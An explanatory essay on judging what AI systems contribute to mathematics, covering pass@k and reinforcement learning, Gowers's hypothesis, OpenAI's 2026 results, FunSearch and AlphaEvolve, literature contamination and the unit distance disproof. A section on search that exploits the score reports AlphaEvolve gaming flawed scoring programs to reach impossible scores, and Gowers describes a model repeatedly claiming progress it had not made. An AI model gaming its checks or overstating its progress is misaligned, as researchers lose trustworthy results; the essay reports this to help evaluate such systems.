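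Even when a checker is fairly strict, most of the solutions it accepts can be wrong if correct attempts are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones. If the probability that an attempt is correct is p = 0.001, then 1,000 attempts produce on average one correct solution and about ten wrong ones that pass, so only about 9% of accepted solutions are right. Making more attempts doesn't change that percentage. Proof assistants help because they accept practically no invalid proofs, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program.

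### Attempts before and after reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve models at mathematics. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. This could teach the model new ways to solve problems, or help it choose the right one sooner from methods it already had. Either change would raise the success rate on a single attempt.

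In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models trained with reinforcement learning and their base models many attempts at the same problems. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models also already assigned a high probability to the solutions their trained versions wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training helps models find solutions more efficiently but gives them no fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

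The base models could have been guessing, especially on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so 1,000 blind guesses will include the right answer 63% of the time. Luck also helps base models more than trained ones, because base models usually give a wider range of answers. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the arguments behind correct answers to problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one valid argument for 24 out of 25 primary-school problems and 5 out of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The pattern was the same for programming problems, where guessing is nearly useless because a program has to pass every test. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although six AIME problems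 is a very small sample.

Guessing is a more serious concern for some of the 2024 results. Brown and colleagues report that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of their competition-style problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000 attempts. They also graded 105 arguments that led to correct answers and found over 90% of them sound. But those arguments came from a Llama model about fifty times larger, working on easier problems, so many of the tiny model's successes may have been lucky guesses.

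In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argued, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that longer reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Research in 2026 has moved on to why the losses occur. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes them to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where training can commit the model to a wrong approach before the rare correct one turns up.

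Zhou and Li located the loss more precisely. Their puzzles ask the model to reach a target using each given number once. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, it can start with "4 ×", as in 4 × 9 − 5 − 7, or with "5 −", as in 5 − 9 + 4 × 7. A program can list every solution, so the researchers knew which openings the model had stopped using. Between steps 50 and 275 of training, success per attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. They then gave the trained model a small hint, the first number and operation of solutions it rarely began on its own, and its rate of completing them rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same hint, the model at step 50 completed only 11.3%, so training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them.

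Yinuo Liu (2026) proved in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. For example, suppose method A always solves 80 of 100 problems, and method B always solves only the other 20. A base model that chooses each method half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If training makes it choose A 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 79.4%, but pass@10 falls to 81.9%. With any number of methods, if each is the only way to solve some of the problems, any shift between them that raises average success must lower success on at least one problem. If, in addition, the problems the base model solves least often can be solved only by methods with below-average success, the base model is certain to overtake the trained one at large k. If one method is at least as good as the others on every problem, shifting toward it causes no such loss.

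The theorem doesn't fully settle the dispute, although Liu presents it as doing so. The proof assumes a fixed list of methods, each with a fixed success rate on each problem, and lets training change only how often the model picks each one. It therefore can't be used to determine whether training can add a method or improve one, which is what the two sides disagree about. Zhou and Li's model did get better at finishing solutions once someone had started them, and the theorem doesn't cover that kind of improvement.

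Other recent work shows that outside help during training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes giving a model a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond the limit of its ability, then applying reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose above the base model's level. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes which outputs a model produces, rather than how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

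The evidence so far suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly improves a model's choice among approaches it could already produce, sometimes making rarer ones less likely. If intelligence consists of choosing promising paths, as Newell and Simon thought, this is still a gain in understanding. However, the largest models that Yue and colleagues tested on mathematics had 32 billion parameters, and Zhou and Li's largest had 14 billion. The much stronger systems now solving research problems may not have the same limits.

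### Gowers's hypothesis

Gowers wrote his August 2026 essay a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. The solutions included the first construction of a non-sofic group, which settled one of the most important questions in group theory, and a proof that certain Ramsey numbers grow faster than exponentially. Gowers noticed that almost all of the most famous problems solved by language models had been solved with examples or counterexamples, and he looked for an explanation.

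Gowers starts from two strengths that models certainly have. They know a lot of mathematics, and they work fast enough to fail many times. These strengths suit problems where trying many unlikely ideas works. Humans would keep an advantage where the solver has to go deeper and deeper into one problem and recognise which directions are promising. Gowers calls this ability a "nose" and thinks models don't yet have it to the same degree. He rejects the idea that models have a special gift for statements of the form "there exists an object such that …", because mathematicians look for objects of some kind in almost every proof, such as a stronger induction hypothesis or a useful intermediate property.

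He then lists eight ways to find an example. The table groups them by how much judgement about progress each one needs.

| Way of finding an example | What it involves | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | Try the standard examples one after another. | Little |
| "Just do it" | Build the object in stages, meeting one more of an infinite list of easy requirements each time. | Little |
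| Random choice | Show that an object chosen at random has a chance of working. | Little, unless the probabilities need new ideas |
| Generic choice | Show that the objects that fail form a negligible set. | Little |
| Combining basic examples | Take products, quotients or limits of standard examples. | Not classified |
| Choosing later | Leave the object unspecified, start proving that it works, and collect the conditions it must meet. | More |
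| Proving the opposite | Try to prove that no example exists, and use what the attempt reveals to narrow the search. | More |
| Successive approximation | Make a plausible guess, work out why it fails, and improve it. | More |

Gowers bases this grouping on what each method requires, not on measured success rates. He doesn't say where combining basic examples belongs, and its place probably depends on how long the construction is. A model can try every product of two standard examples, but the number of possibilities grows very quickly with each added step. His own session with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro fits the last row fairly well, since the model replaced the component that Rajagopal had identified as the obstacle.

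Gowers bases his view that models are poor at judging which directions are promising on his use of a later model, ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, on open problems. It often suggested approaches that seemed promising until he thought about them carefully. It also repeatedly reported that it had reduced the question to a much narrower one, but after five such reports without visible progress, he no longer found them encouraging. He thinks training might not fix this, because published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models are trained on few examples of good and bad directions, and because a model that can run a huge search gains little from pruning it.

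If Gowers is right, models should struggle most with deep problems that have many plausible moves at each step. When every step has ten options, a blind search needs ten times as many attempts to go one step deeper. But he thinks that within a year or two, models may be as good as humans at judging which moves are promising.

Testing the hypothesis is difficult because an idea that appears to come from deep thought may have come from somebody else's paper. Gowers proposes giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models partly shielded from the mathematical literature, then seeing what the solved problems have in common. He also suggests penalizing models during training for exploring too many dead ends or taking answers from the literature, which might encourage them to prune their search more like humans do.

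A proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would persuade Gowers. The problem is to find how many points one can choose in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, so that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). The solution far surpassed the earlier bounds, using a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying. Mathematicians then rushed to find other uses for the method. He would want an AI's method to be hard to find by accident and to seem natural in hindsight.

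### The October results as a test

In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 of these (21%) as counterexamples. This is strong evidence against the idea that models can do little except find counterexamples, but Gowers had already said that they could also prove difficult theorems. It is weaker evidence against his own claim, which was about the most famous results and included examples that contradict no firmly held belief, such as the non-sofic group. To find out whether models are better at finding counterexamples, we would need their success rate on each kind of problem among the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI posed.

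One October theorem had part of the surprise Gowers was looking for. It shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of the primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari calling it a result "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis). But they also report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Gowers asked for a surprising method, and a clever combination of known methods can produce a surprising theorem.

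The October results used too little computation for thousands of agents to have worked on a typical problem, but enough for extensive search within one run. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between 1 and 20 million tokens. If exploring an idea takes 10,000 tokens, that is enough for between 100 and 2,000 ideas. A run that counts as one attempt in pass@1 may therefore contain hundreds of failed ideas, and only the reasoning trace could show how the model chose among them.

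### What to report

For each problem, a report should define an attempt and give the number of attempts and the number that succeeded. It should also include the problems the model never solved, because a company that tries 4,000 problems once each gets many chances to be lucky, just as it does when it tries one problem 4,000 times.

Reports should give the success rate for every number of attempts, from one up to the largest tested, because very different systems can have the same rate at any single number. A model that solves each problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@100 of 63%. So does a model that solves 63% of problems on the first attempt and never solves the rest. Only the first model can gain from further attempts, and it can gain a great deal.

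The total cost should include failed attempts and checking. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens "needed to find solutions" to its ten August problems would cost roughly $2,000. That could mean the cost of the successful runs alone or everything OpenAI spent on those problems. If only one run in fifty succeeds, the full cost could be fifty times the cost of the successful runs.

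The report should say who or what chose the winning attempt, how many candidates there were, and whether the selector knew the answer. A mathematician who read 200 drafts and recognised the good one supplied part of the judgement. If a proof assistant accepted the first valid proof, the selection added no mathematical ideas, and the success rate per attempt shows how much search was needed.

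## What solvers and program search contribute

A language model can leave much of a search to conventional software, which tries candidates far faster and with less computation than the model needs to write them. The model may translate the problem into a form that an existing solver accepts, or write a new program that searches for the answer. A harness may also call the model thousands of times to propose changes to programs, and keep the versions that score best. In each case, a reader of the final answer could easily credit the model with work that the software did.

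### Translating a problem for a solver

The chessboard puzzle shows how much the translation can matter. With two opposite corners missing, there are 108 ways to place a single domino on the board. A model could give a SAT solver one true-or-false variable for each placement and require that exactly one of the placements covering each square be true. The solver would find that no assignment works, but typically by working through cases, and the number of cases grows very quickly with the size of the board.

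The model could instead write the same conditions as 62 linear equations, one for each square. In each equation, the variables for the placements covering that square add up to 1. Linear algebra software finds almost at once that these equations contradict each other. As in the colouring argument, adding the equations for one colour gives a total of 32 dominoes, while adding those for the other gives 30. The software can also print the multipliers that produce the contradiction. Apart from rescaling, the only possible multipliers are +1 for every square of one colour and −1 for every square of the other.

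The software would therefore return the colouring even to a model that had never mentioned colours. A routine calculation would have produced the key idea, but only because someone had chosen to use linear equations. That choice was an important contribution if the model made it, but a large hint if the user suggested it.

### Writing code that searches

HorizonMath, a benchmark from researchers at Oxford, tests models on more than 100 problems whose answers are hard to find but easy for a program to check. Models answer with a Python function. Damianakis (2026) reports in *Your AI Model Isn't Reasoning. It's Searching* that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7% of the problems in March 2026, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 3% each. Only GPT-5.4 Pro improved on published results, and it did so on two problems.

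In one of the two problems, the goal is to position 128 thin triangles so that their combined area is as small as possible. GPT-5.4 Pro's code started from a structured arrangement and moved the triangles a little at a time to reduce the area, with extra passes to escape dead ends. For the other problem, which concerns a bound on Ramsey numbers, the code tried a grid of starting coefficients, then refined the best one. Damianakis concludes that the model was searching and did not need to understand either problem in any depth.

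This describes what the code did, but the model also wrote the code and chose its starting point. How much those choices contributed depends on how well an ordinary optimiser would have done from a random start, and Damianakis does not report that comparison. There is some reason to think the triangle problem is easy for search methods. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve beat a published construction for a very similar problem within 5 to 10 steps. AlphaEvolve's arrangements were irregular and lacked the self-similar pattern of the human constructions.

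### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind, is the simplest example of an evolutionary loop. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap-set problem, choosing as many grid points as possible with no three on a line. The loop works as follows:

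1. People write a scoring function and a seed program. Here the score is the size of the set. The fixed part of the program adds points one at a time, always taking the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. Only the function that assigns priorities can change, and at first it gives every point the same priority.
2. The harness picks two stored priority functions, favouring high scores and short code. It labels them version 0 and version 1 and adds the heading of a version 2, which the model then writes.
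3. Software runs the new function and scores the result. It discards programs that crash, run too long or produce an invalid set.
4. The harness stores the valid programs in several separate groups, so that one early success can't take over the whole collection. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each with the best program from a surviving group.
5. The cycle repeats, for a total of about a million model outputs.

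In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs found it.

People can put a lot of mathematical insight into the setup. The rule for adding points guarantees a valid set, so the model doesn't have to account for lines. The score rewards partial progress, since a set of 480 points scores higher than one of 470. Searching through short programs instead of lists of points also favours sets with a pattern, which suits a problem whose best solutions are probably highly structured.

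The model can contribute insight when it writes a new version, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt it contributed much here. They believe it made little use of the problem's context and served as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". The scoring and selection steps would be the same for a different problem.

People can also add insight by reading the results. The largest cap sets in n dimensions grow in size roughly like Cⁿ, and the team used FunSearch to raise the best known lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the winning program treated the coordinates in four groups of three, and confirmed that the object it built had a corresponding symmetry. They restricted the search to symmetric objects, which made much larger cases feasible, and the bound rose to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the gain came after people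 spotted the symmetry, although they might never have looked for it without the program.

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with stronger models. It edits whole files, up to hundreds of lines long, gives the model more feedback, and needs thousands of model outputs instead of millions. In what Georgiev and colleagues call "search mode", each evolving program is itself a search program with a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. One call to the model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

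*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a report on three problems tackled with AlphaEvolve, lists the jobs left to the mathematician: designing a score that reflects the intended mathematics, interpreting the constructions, and proving that whatever works in the tested cases works in general.

### Large hypercubes in the graph of permutations

Williamson uses one AlphaEvolve discovery to show mathematicians what a language model can add to a search. The discovery concerns a graph whose vertices are the orderings of n objects, with two orderings joined if swapping two objects turns one into the other. The problem is to find the largest hypercube this graph contains. A hypercube of dimension d has 2^d corners, each joined to d others, so an ordinary cube has dimension 3. The graph for four objects has 24 vertices and contains a hypercube of dimension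 4.

The team's paper, *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026), explains that the score was the d-invariant, which a program can compute quickly from a pair of orderings. The d-invariant equals the hypercube's dimension when the orderings between the pair form a hypercube. The mathematicians already had a construction that gave 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n, and wanted to know whether it was the best possible.

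The mathematicians first ran FunSearch with a small model from Mistral, spending about $10 in total. Within half an hour, FunSearch found programs whose scores also grew like 2n. The mathematicians then changed one number in the code by hand and got 2n − 5 for every n, which was no better than what they already had.

They then switched to AlphaEvolve with Google's Gemini models. In the prompt, they stated the known bound, asked for a general construction instead of a search, and ended with encouragement. The score was the average over all n from 10 to 50, so a trick that worked for only one size would add little to it. After a few hours the results were slightly better but still seemed to grow like 2n. By morning the run had found a program that did much better. It had tested 3,000 to 5,000 programs and cost about $70 in model calls.

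When n = 2^m, the new d-invariant is m × 2^(m−1). This equals the old value of 12 at n = 8 but is 32 instead of 28 at n = 16, and 80 instead of 60 at n = 32. It is also at least half the largest dimension any hypercube in the graph could have.

The program was long and cluttered, with an optimisation routine that almost never ran and a search through many constructions that always ended at the same one. The mathematicians took several days to "decompile" it, in Williamson's word. The part that mattered wrote each number from 0 to n − 1 in binary and reversed the digits. For n = 8 this gives the ordering 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7, and the other member of the pair is the same list backwards.

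They then worked out why this produces a hypercube. An ordering can be drawn as an n × n grid, where n = 2^m, with one mark in each row and column. The grid can be cut into equal rectangles of area n whose sides are powers of two. An ordering lies between the two bit-reversed ones exactly when every such rectangle, of every shape, contains one mark. Each rectangle of twice that area then contains two marks, which can slope up or down. There are m × 2^(m−1) of these larger rectangles, and every combination of slopes occurs exactly once, so the orderings form a hypercube with one dimension for each larger rectangle. For n = 8 there are 12 larger rectangles and 2^12, or 4,096, orderings.

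The successful program gave the construction without explaining why it worked. The researchers had chosen the question, the score and the range of sizes, and suspected from the start that large d-invariants were related to hypercubes. They had already found the right pair of orderings for n = 8, but hadn't noticed the pattern of reversed binary digits. Afterwards they had a proof for every power of two, which neither the program nor its scores could provide.

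The model's contribution is harder to determine. Ellenberg and colleagues searched the logs and found that the model had mentioned bit reversal by name and had written programs that computed exactly the right orderings for powers of two. Those programs did badly at other sizes, so their average scores were low and the search loop discarded them. The successful program came from a different line of programs. Because the maximum d-invariant never falls as n grows, the score could have credited each size with the best result up to that size, which would have rewarded the discarded programs. The model had therefore produced the key pattern earlier than the final result suggests, but nothing in the published account indicates that it had a reason to expect the pattern to work.

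Stronger models may have caused the leap from 2n, but the prompt, the range of sizes, the harness and the running time also changed, so the two experiments can't show which change was responsible.

### Search that exploits the score

A search will raise its score even by exploiting errors in how the score is computed. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes instead of solutions. In the first problem they attempted, they sought a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself stays as large as possible. The scoring program estimated the overlaps by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a wildly irregular function for which these estimates were badly wrong and the scores were impossibly high.

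Other loopholes arose when a score checked a condition, such as being positive everywhere, at only a sample of points, or when it relied on the judgement of a cheap language model. For the overlap problem, the team recommends allowing only step functions with fixed step sizes. For some other problems, they used exact arithmetic, which is slower but eliminates the estimation error.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), on an AlphaEvolve experiment in algebraic geometry, also reports apparently perfect scores that came from a weak set of test cases or a scoring defect. Impossible scores are easy to notice, but if a flaw makes a result look only slightly better than the record, the result could easily be mistaken for a discovery.

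An unexpected result can also expose a human mistake. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to confirm their description of the region where a certain inequality about polynomials holds. It found a slightly larger region than they expected. The larger region was correct, because they had overlooked the requirement that the polynomial's roots sum to zero.

### Separating the contributions

A fair experiment would run the same problems with the solver alone, the model alone and the two together. In the solver-alone condition, somebody still has to translate the problem for the solver, and the best choice is a plain translation by a competent programmer who doesn't know the solution. In the model-alone condition, the experimenter switches off code execution but leaves the model the same amount of computation.

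Suppose the success rates are as follows:

| | Without the solver | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0% | 20% |
| With the model | 10% | 70% |

If the model and the solver succeeded on different problems, together they would solve at most 30%. The other 40 points appear only when they work together, so they can't be credited to either one alone. Adding the solver to the model raises success by 60 points, and adding the model to the solver raises it by 50. A company that sells solvers could quote the first figure and a company that sells models the second, but the two add up to 110 points, more than the combined system's 70, because both include the shared 40. Splitting those 40 points equally would credit the solver with 40 points in total and the model with 30, but this is a bookkeeping rule and doesn't explain how the system works.

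A further condition could give the solver translations written by an expert who doesn't know the solutions. If the solver then succeeds on 65% of the problems, the model was mostly doing what any expert would have done. If it succeeds on only 25%, the model's translations probably contained real insight into the problems.

Three other replacements are useful for testing an evolutionary loop. Replacing the model's edits with random ones tests whether the model's knowledge of code and mathematics matters at all. Using a weaker model tests how much of that knowledge the loop needs. Replacing evolution with repeated sampling, where the model writes many independent programs and the best is kept, tests whether evolution adds anything. Each comparison should use equal compute. Random edits take so little compute that comparing equal numbers of edits would make the model look better than it is.

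### Published comparisons

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared an evolutionary system with much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. It used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, because AlphaEvolve's code was not public, and gave each method $20 per problem. Plain repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A slightly more elaborate method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, matched or beat it on six. This method doesn't favour high-scoring programs until it picks the final winner, so evolutionary selection seems to have added little on these problems.

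The simpler methods sometimes do worse than AlphaEvolve. The sequential method matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems. In one of the other five, the goal was to fit as many spheres as possible around a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Both simpler methods fit 438, while AlphaEvolve fit 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so this gap doesn't show that its evolutionary loop was better. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is also limited, because it uses only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

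How people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and every method they ran reached 0.3482. The restatement gained nearly twenty times as much as the search. In another test, ShinkaEvolve matched its best published circle packing in three out of three runs with its usual expert hints, and in one out of three without them. With so few runs, even if the hints made no difference, a split this favourable to them would happen by chance about one time in five.

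AlphaEvolve's developers report much larger effects from expert input. They asked it for a type of set in a finite plane with q² points, where q is a perfect square. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. When they told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how, it found such sets almost immediately. On a different problem, about sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a long range, it could not beat the record until they gave it code for a classical construction.

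In the tests described here, more search made up for a weaker model on the easier problems but not on the hardest one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch's results were not very sensitive to which model they used. With AlphaEvolve, on a fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times more per token, so the cheap model cost less overall. On the harder problem of the sets in finite spaces, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open system, reports a test on a packing problem with gpt-oss-20B, a small open model. With that model, the system fell short of AlphaEvolve's score within the normal budget but passed it after 50 more rounds.

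Search can also stall for lack of ideas. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), 100 rounds of evolution raised the score on one scientific problem only from 0.791 to 0.797. Adding a component that looked for ideas in the research literature led to clear further gains.

There is less evidence on random edits. Genetic programming, an older kind of evolutionary system, makes random changes from a list that people usually have to design for each problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a language model makes this work unnecessary because it has learned from human code which changes are sensible. That is a real contribution, but it depends more on knowledge of programming than on understanding cap sets.

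### Are models only idea generators?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued with colleagues in a 2024 position paper that language models cannot reliably plan or check their own plans. On this view, a model is useful for proposing candidate ideas, while an external checker tests them and reports any problems to the model. Any guarantee that the final answer is correct comes from the checker. FunSearch fits this description closely, and its creators describe the model's role in much the same way.

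One reply is that people also depend on tools. A mathematician who tests small cases by computer still gets credit for the theorem, and most mathematicians would want someone else to check a long proof, so needing a checker does not show a lack of understanding. If Newell and Simon were right, proposing good candidate solutions already takes intelligence.

Framing a problem for a solver can take insight, as the chessboard equations and the restated inequality both suggest. That is a reason to credit whoever did the framing. In the published FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work, it was mostly people who chose the score, the fixed part of the program and the class of objects to search.

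The evidence that the model contributes more comes from more recent results. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought that proving theorems was beyond FunSearch's scope, because it was unclear how to score a partial proof. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and relatively few were counterexamples. For most of them, the agent probably had no score to improve step by step and had to judge for itself which lines of argument to pursue. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only supply guesses for an outside program to sort.

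Those results still needed checking, as Kambhampati would expect, and they don't show how the models perform without tools. An agent that works for hours may write and run a lot of code. OpenAI could measure how much that code contributes by running the same agent on the same problems with code execution switched off, and publishing both success rates.

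## What the existing literature contributes

A model that works alone, without hints or code, still has what it learned from its training text, which includes far more mathematics than anyone could read. An idea in its proof may come from a paper in another field or a passing remark in an old one, but readers who have never seen the idea tend to credit it to the proof's author. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that solved one of Paul Erdős's problems, although the paper's author hadn't realised it. If Gemini had given the argument without the reference, most readers would have thought it was a new discovery.

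Tao (2026), in the essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that announcements of AI results often leave out "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe this contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to real research.

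### From reciting to recombining

The pigeonhole principle can illustrate the whole range. If there are more letters than pigeonholes, at least one hole must receive two letters.

A problem from the 1972 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that any ten different two-digit numbers include two separate groups with the same sum. Ten numbers form 1,023 groups, and no group can add up to more than 945, the sum of the numbers from 90 to 99. Two groups must therefore have the same sum, and removing any numbers they share leaves two separate groups whose sums are still equal. This solution is all over the internet, so a model can solve the problem by reciting it from memory.

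In the middle of the range, a model adapts a known argument. For example, with eleven numbers from 1 to 191, the argument barely works, because there are 2,047 groups and the largest possible sum is 2,046. If the numbers can go up to 192, the largest possible sum is 2,057 and the argument fails. A model that copied the published proof without redoing the count would give an invalid proof when the limit is 192.

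Further along, a model combines results that nobody has put together before. Take a prime that is one more than a multiple of 4, such as 13. Such a prime is known to divide some square plus one, and here 5² + 1 = 26 = 2 × 13. If a and b each run from 0 to 3, there are 16 pairs but only 13 possible remainders when a − 5b is divided by 13, so by the pigeonhole principle two pairs must leave the same remainder. Here a = 3, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 2 both leave 3. Subtracting one pair from the other gives 3 and −2, and 3² + 2² = 13. The same steps prove that every prime of this kind is a sum of two squares, which neither the known fact nor the pigeonhole principle proves by itself.

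Whoever first combined the ideas in a textbook proof did original mathematics, but a model that prints the same proof today is probably reciting it, because textbooks have contained it for generations. To judge where a solution falls between recitation and original work, we therefore need to know what was in print when the model was trained. Even then the judgment can be difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous open problem may fall to a small change in an existing method that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

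### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand of Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT about it, which gave him a reference to a published solution. According to Scientific American, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

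Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened. GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about, and "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had done a very good literature search, which was useful to mathematicians but gave no evidence that it could solve the problems itself.

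By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved. Most of this help was still literature search. In many other cases, models had combined existing theorems, often in conversation with mathematicians. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof with little human input. The website's count of solved problems includes all three kinds of result, so the total is a poor measure of how well models can do mathematics.

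### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n, because each point inside it has four neighbours at distance 1.

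Erdős got more pairs from the same grid by choosing a different distance as the unit. A point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these into unit distances. Choosing √1105 gives each such point 32 neighbours, because 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 is a product of three primes that are each one more than a multiple of 4. With more primes of this kind, the number of neighbours grows without limit, but very slowly.

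Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and expected that for every ε > 0 there would be fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs once n is large enough. OpenAI's model proved that this is false for some fixed ε. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof, with ε about 6 × 10^−38, and separate comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that one of the nine, Will Sawin, soon raised ε to about 0.014. The true value could still be as high as 1/3.

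### How the construction works

The points of Erdős's grid are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Some primes can be factored in this system, for example 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. Adding this number to a point moves the point one unit, so each number of length 1 can give a point another neighbour. Erdős obtained more of these numbers by using more primes, while the model kept the list of primes fixed and made the number system larger.

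These larger systems are called number fields. Mathematicians build them by adding roots such as i or √5 to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two for a + bi. The proof then has four steps:

1. Take a sequence of fields whose degree grows without limit. Each prime on the fixed list must split into as many factors as the degree allows, in pairs like 2 + i and 2 − i.
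2. Choose one factor from each pair. The number of possible choices grows exponentially with the degree.
3. Not every choice corresponds to an actual number in the field, but the choices fall into a limited number of classes. By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains many of them, and comparing the choices in that class produces many numbers of length 1.
4. Take the field's whole numbers, divide them all by a fixed number, keep those in a bounded region and plot them in the plane.

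If the degree is 2f, the resulting set has at most B^f points, which have at least A^f neighbours on average, where A and B are constants and A is greater than 1. For a set of n points, the average is therefore at least n^(log A / log B). If A were 2 and B were 1,000, this bound would be about n^0.1. In Erdős's grid, the average grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

### Where the ingredients came from

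The construction needs fields that grow without their whole numbers becoming too sparse. Golod and Shafarevich proved decades earlier that suitable sequences of these fields exist. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna built sequences in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the proof needs. Ellenberg and Venkatesh applied the pigeonhole principle to factors of small primes in a similar way, but they needed it to produce only one number, while the new proof needs many. Lenstra used the same kind of sequence to build error-correcting codes.

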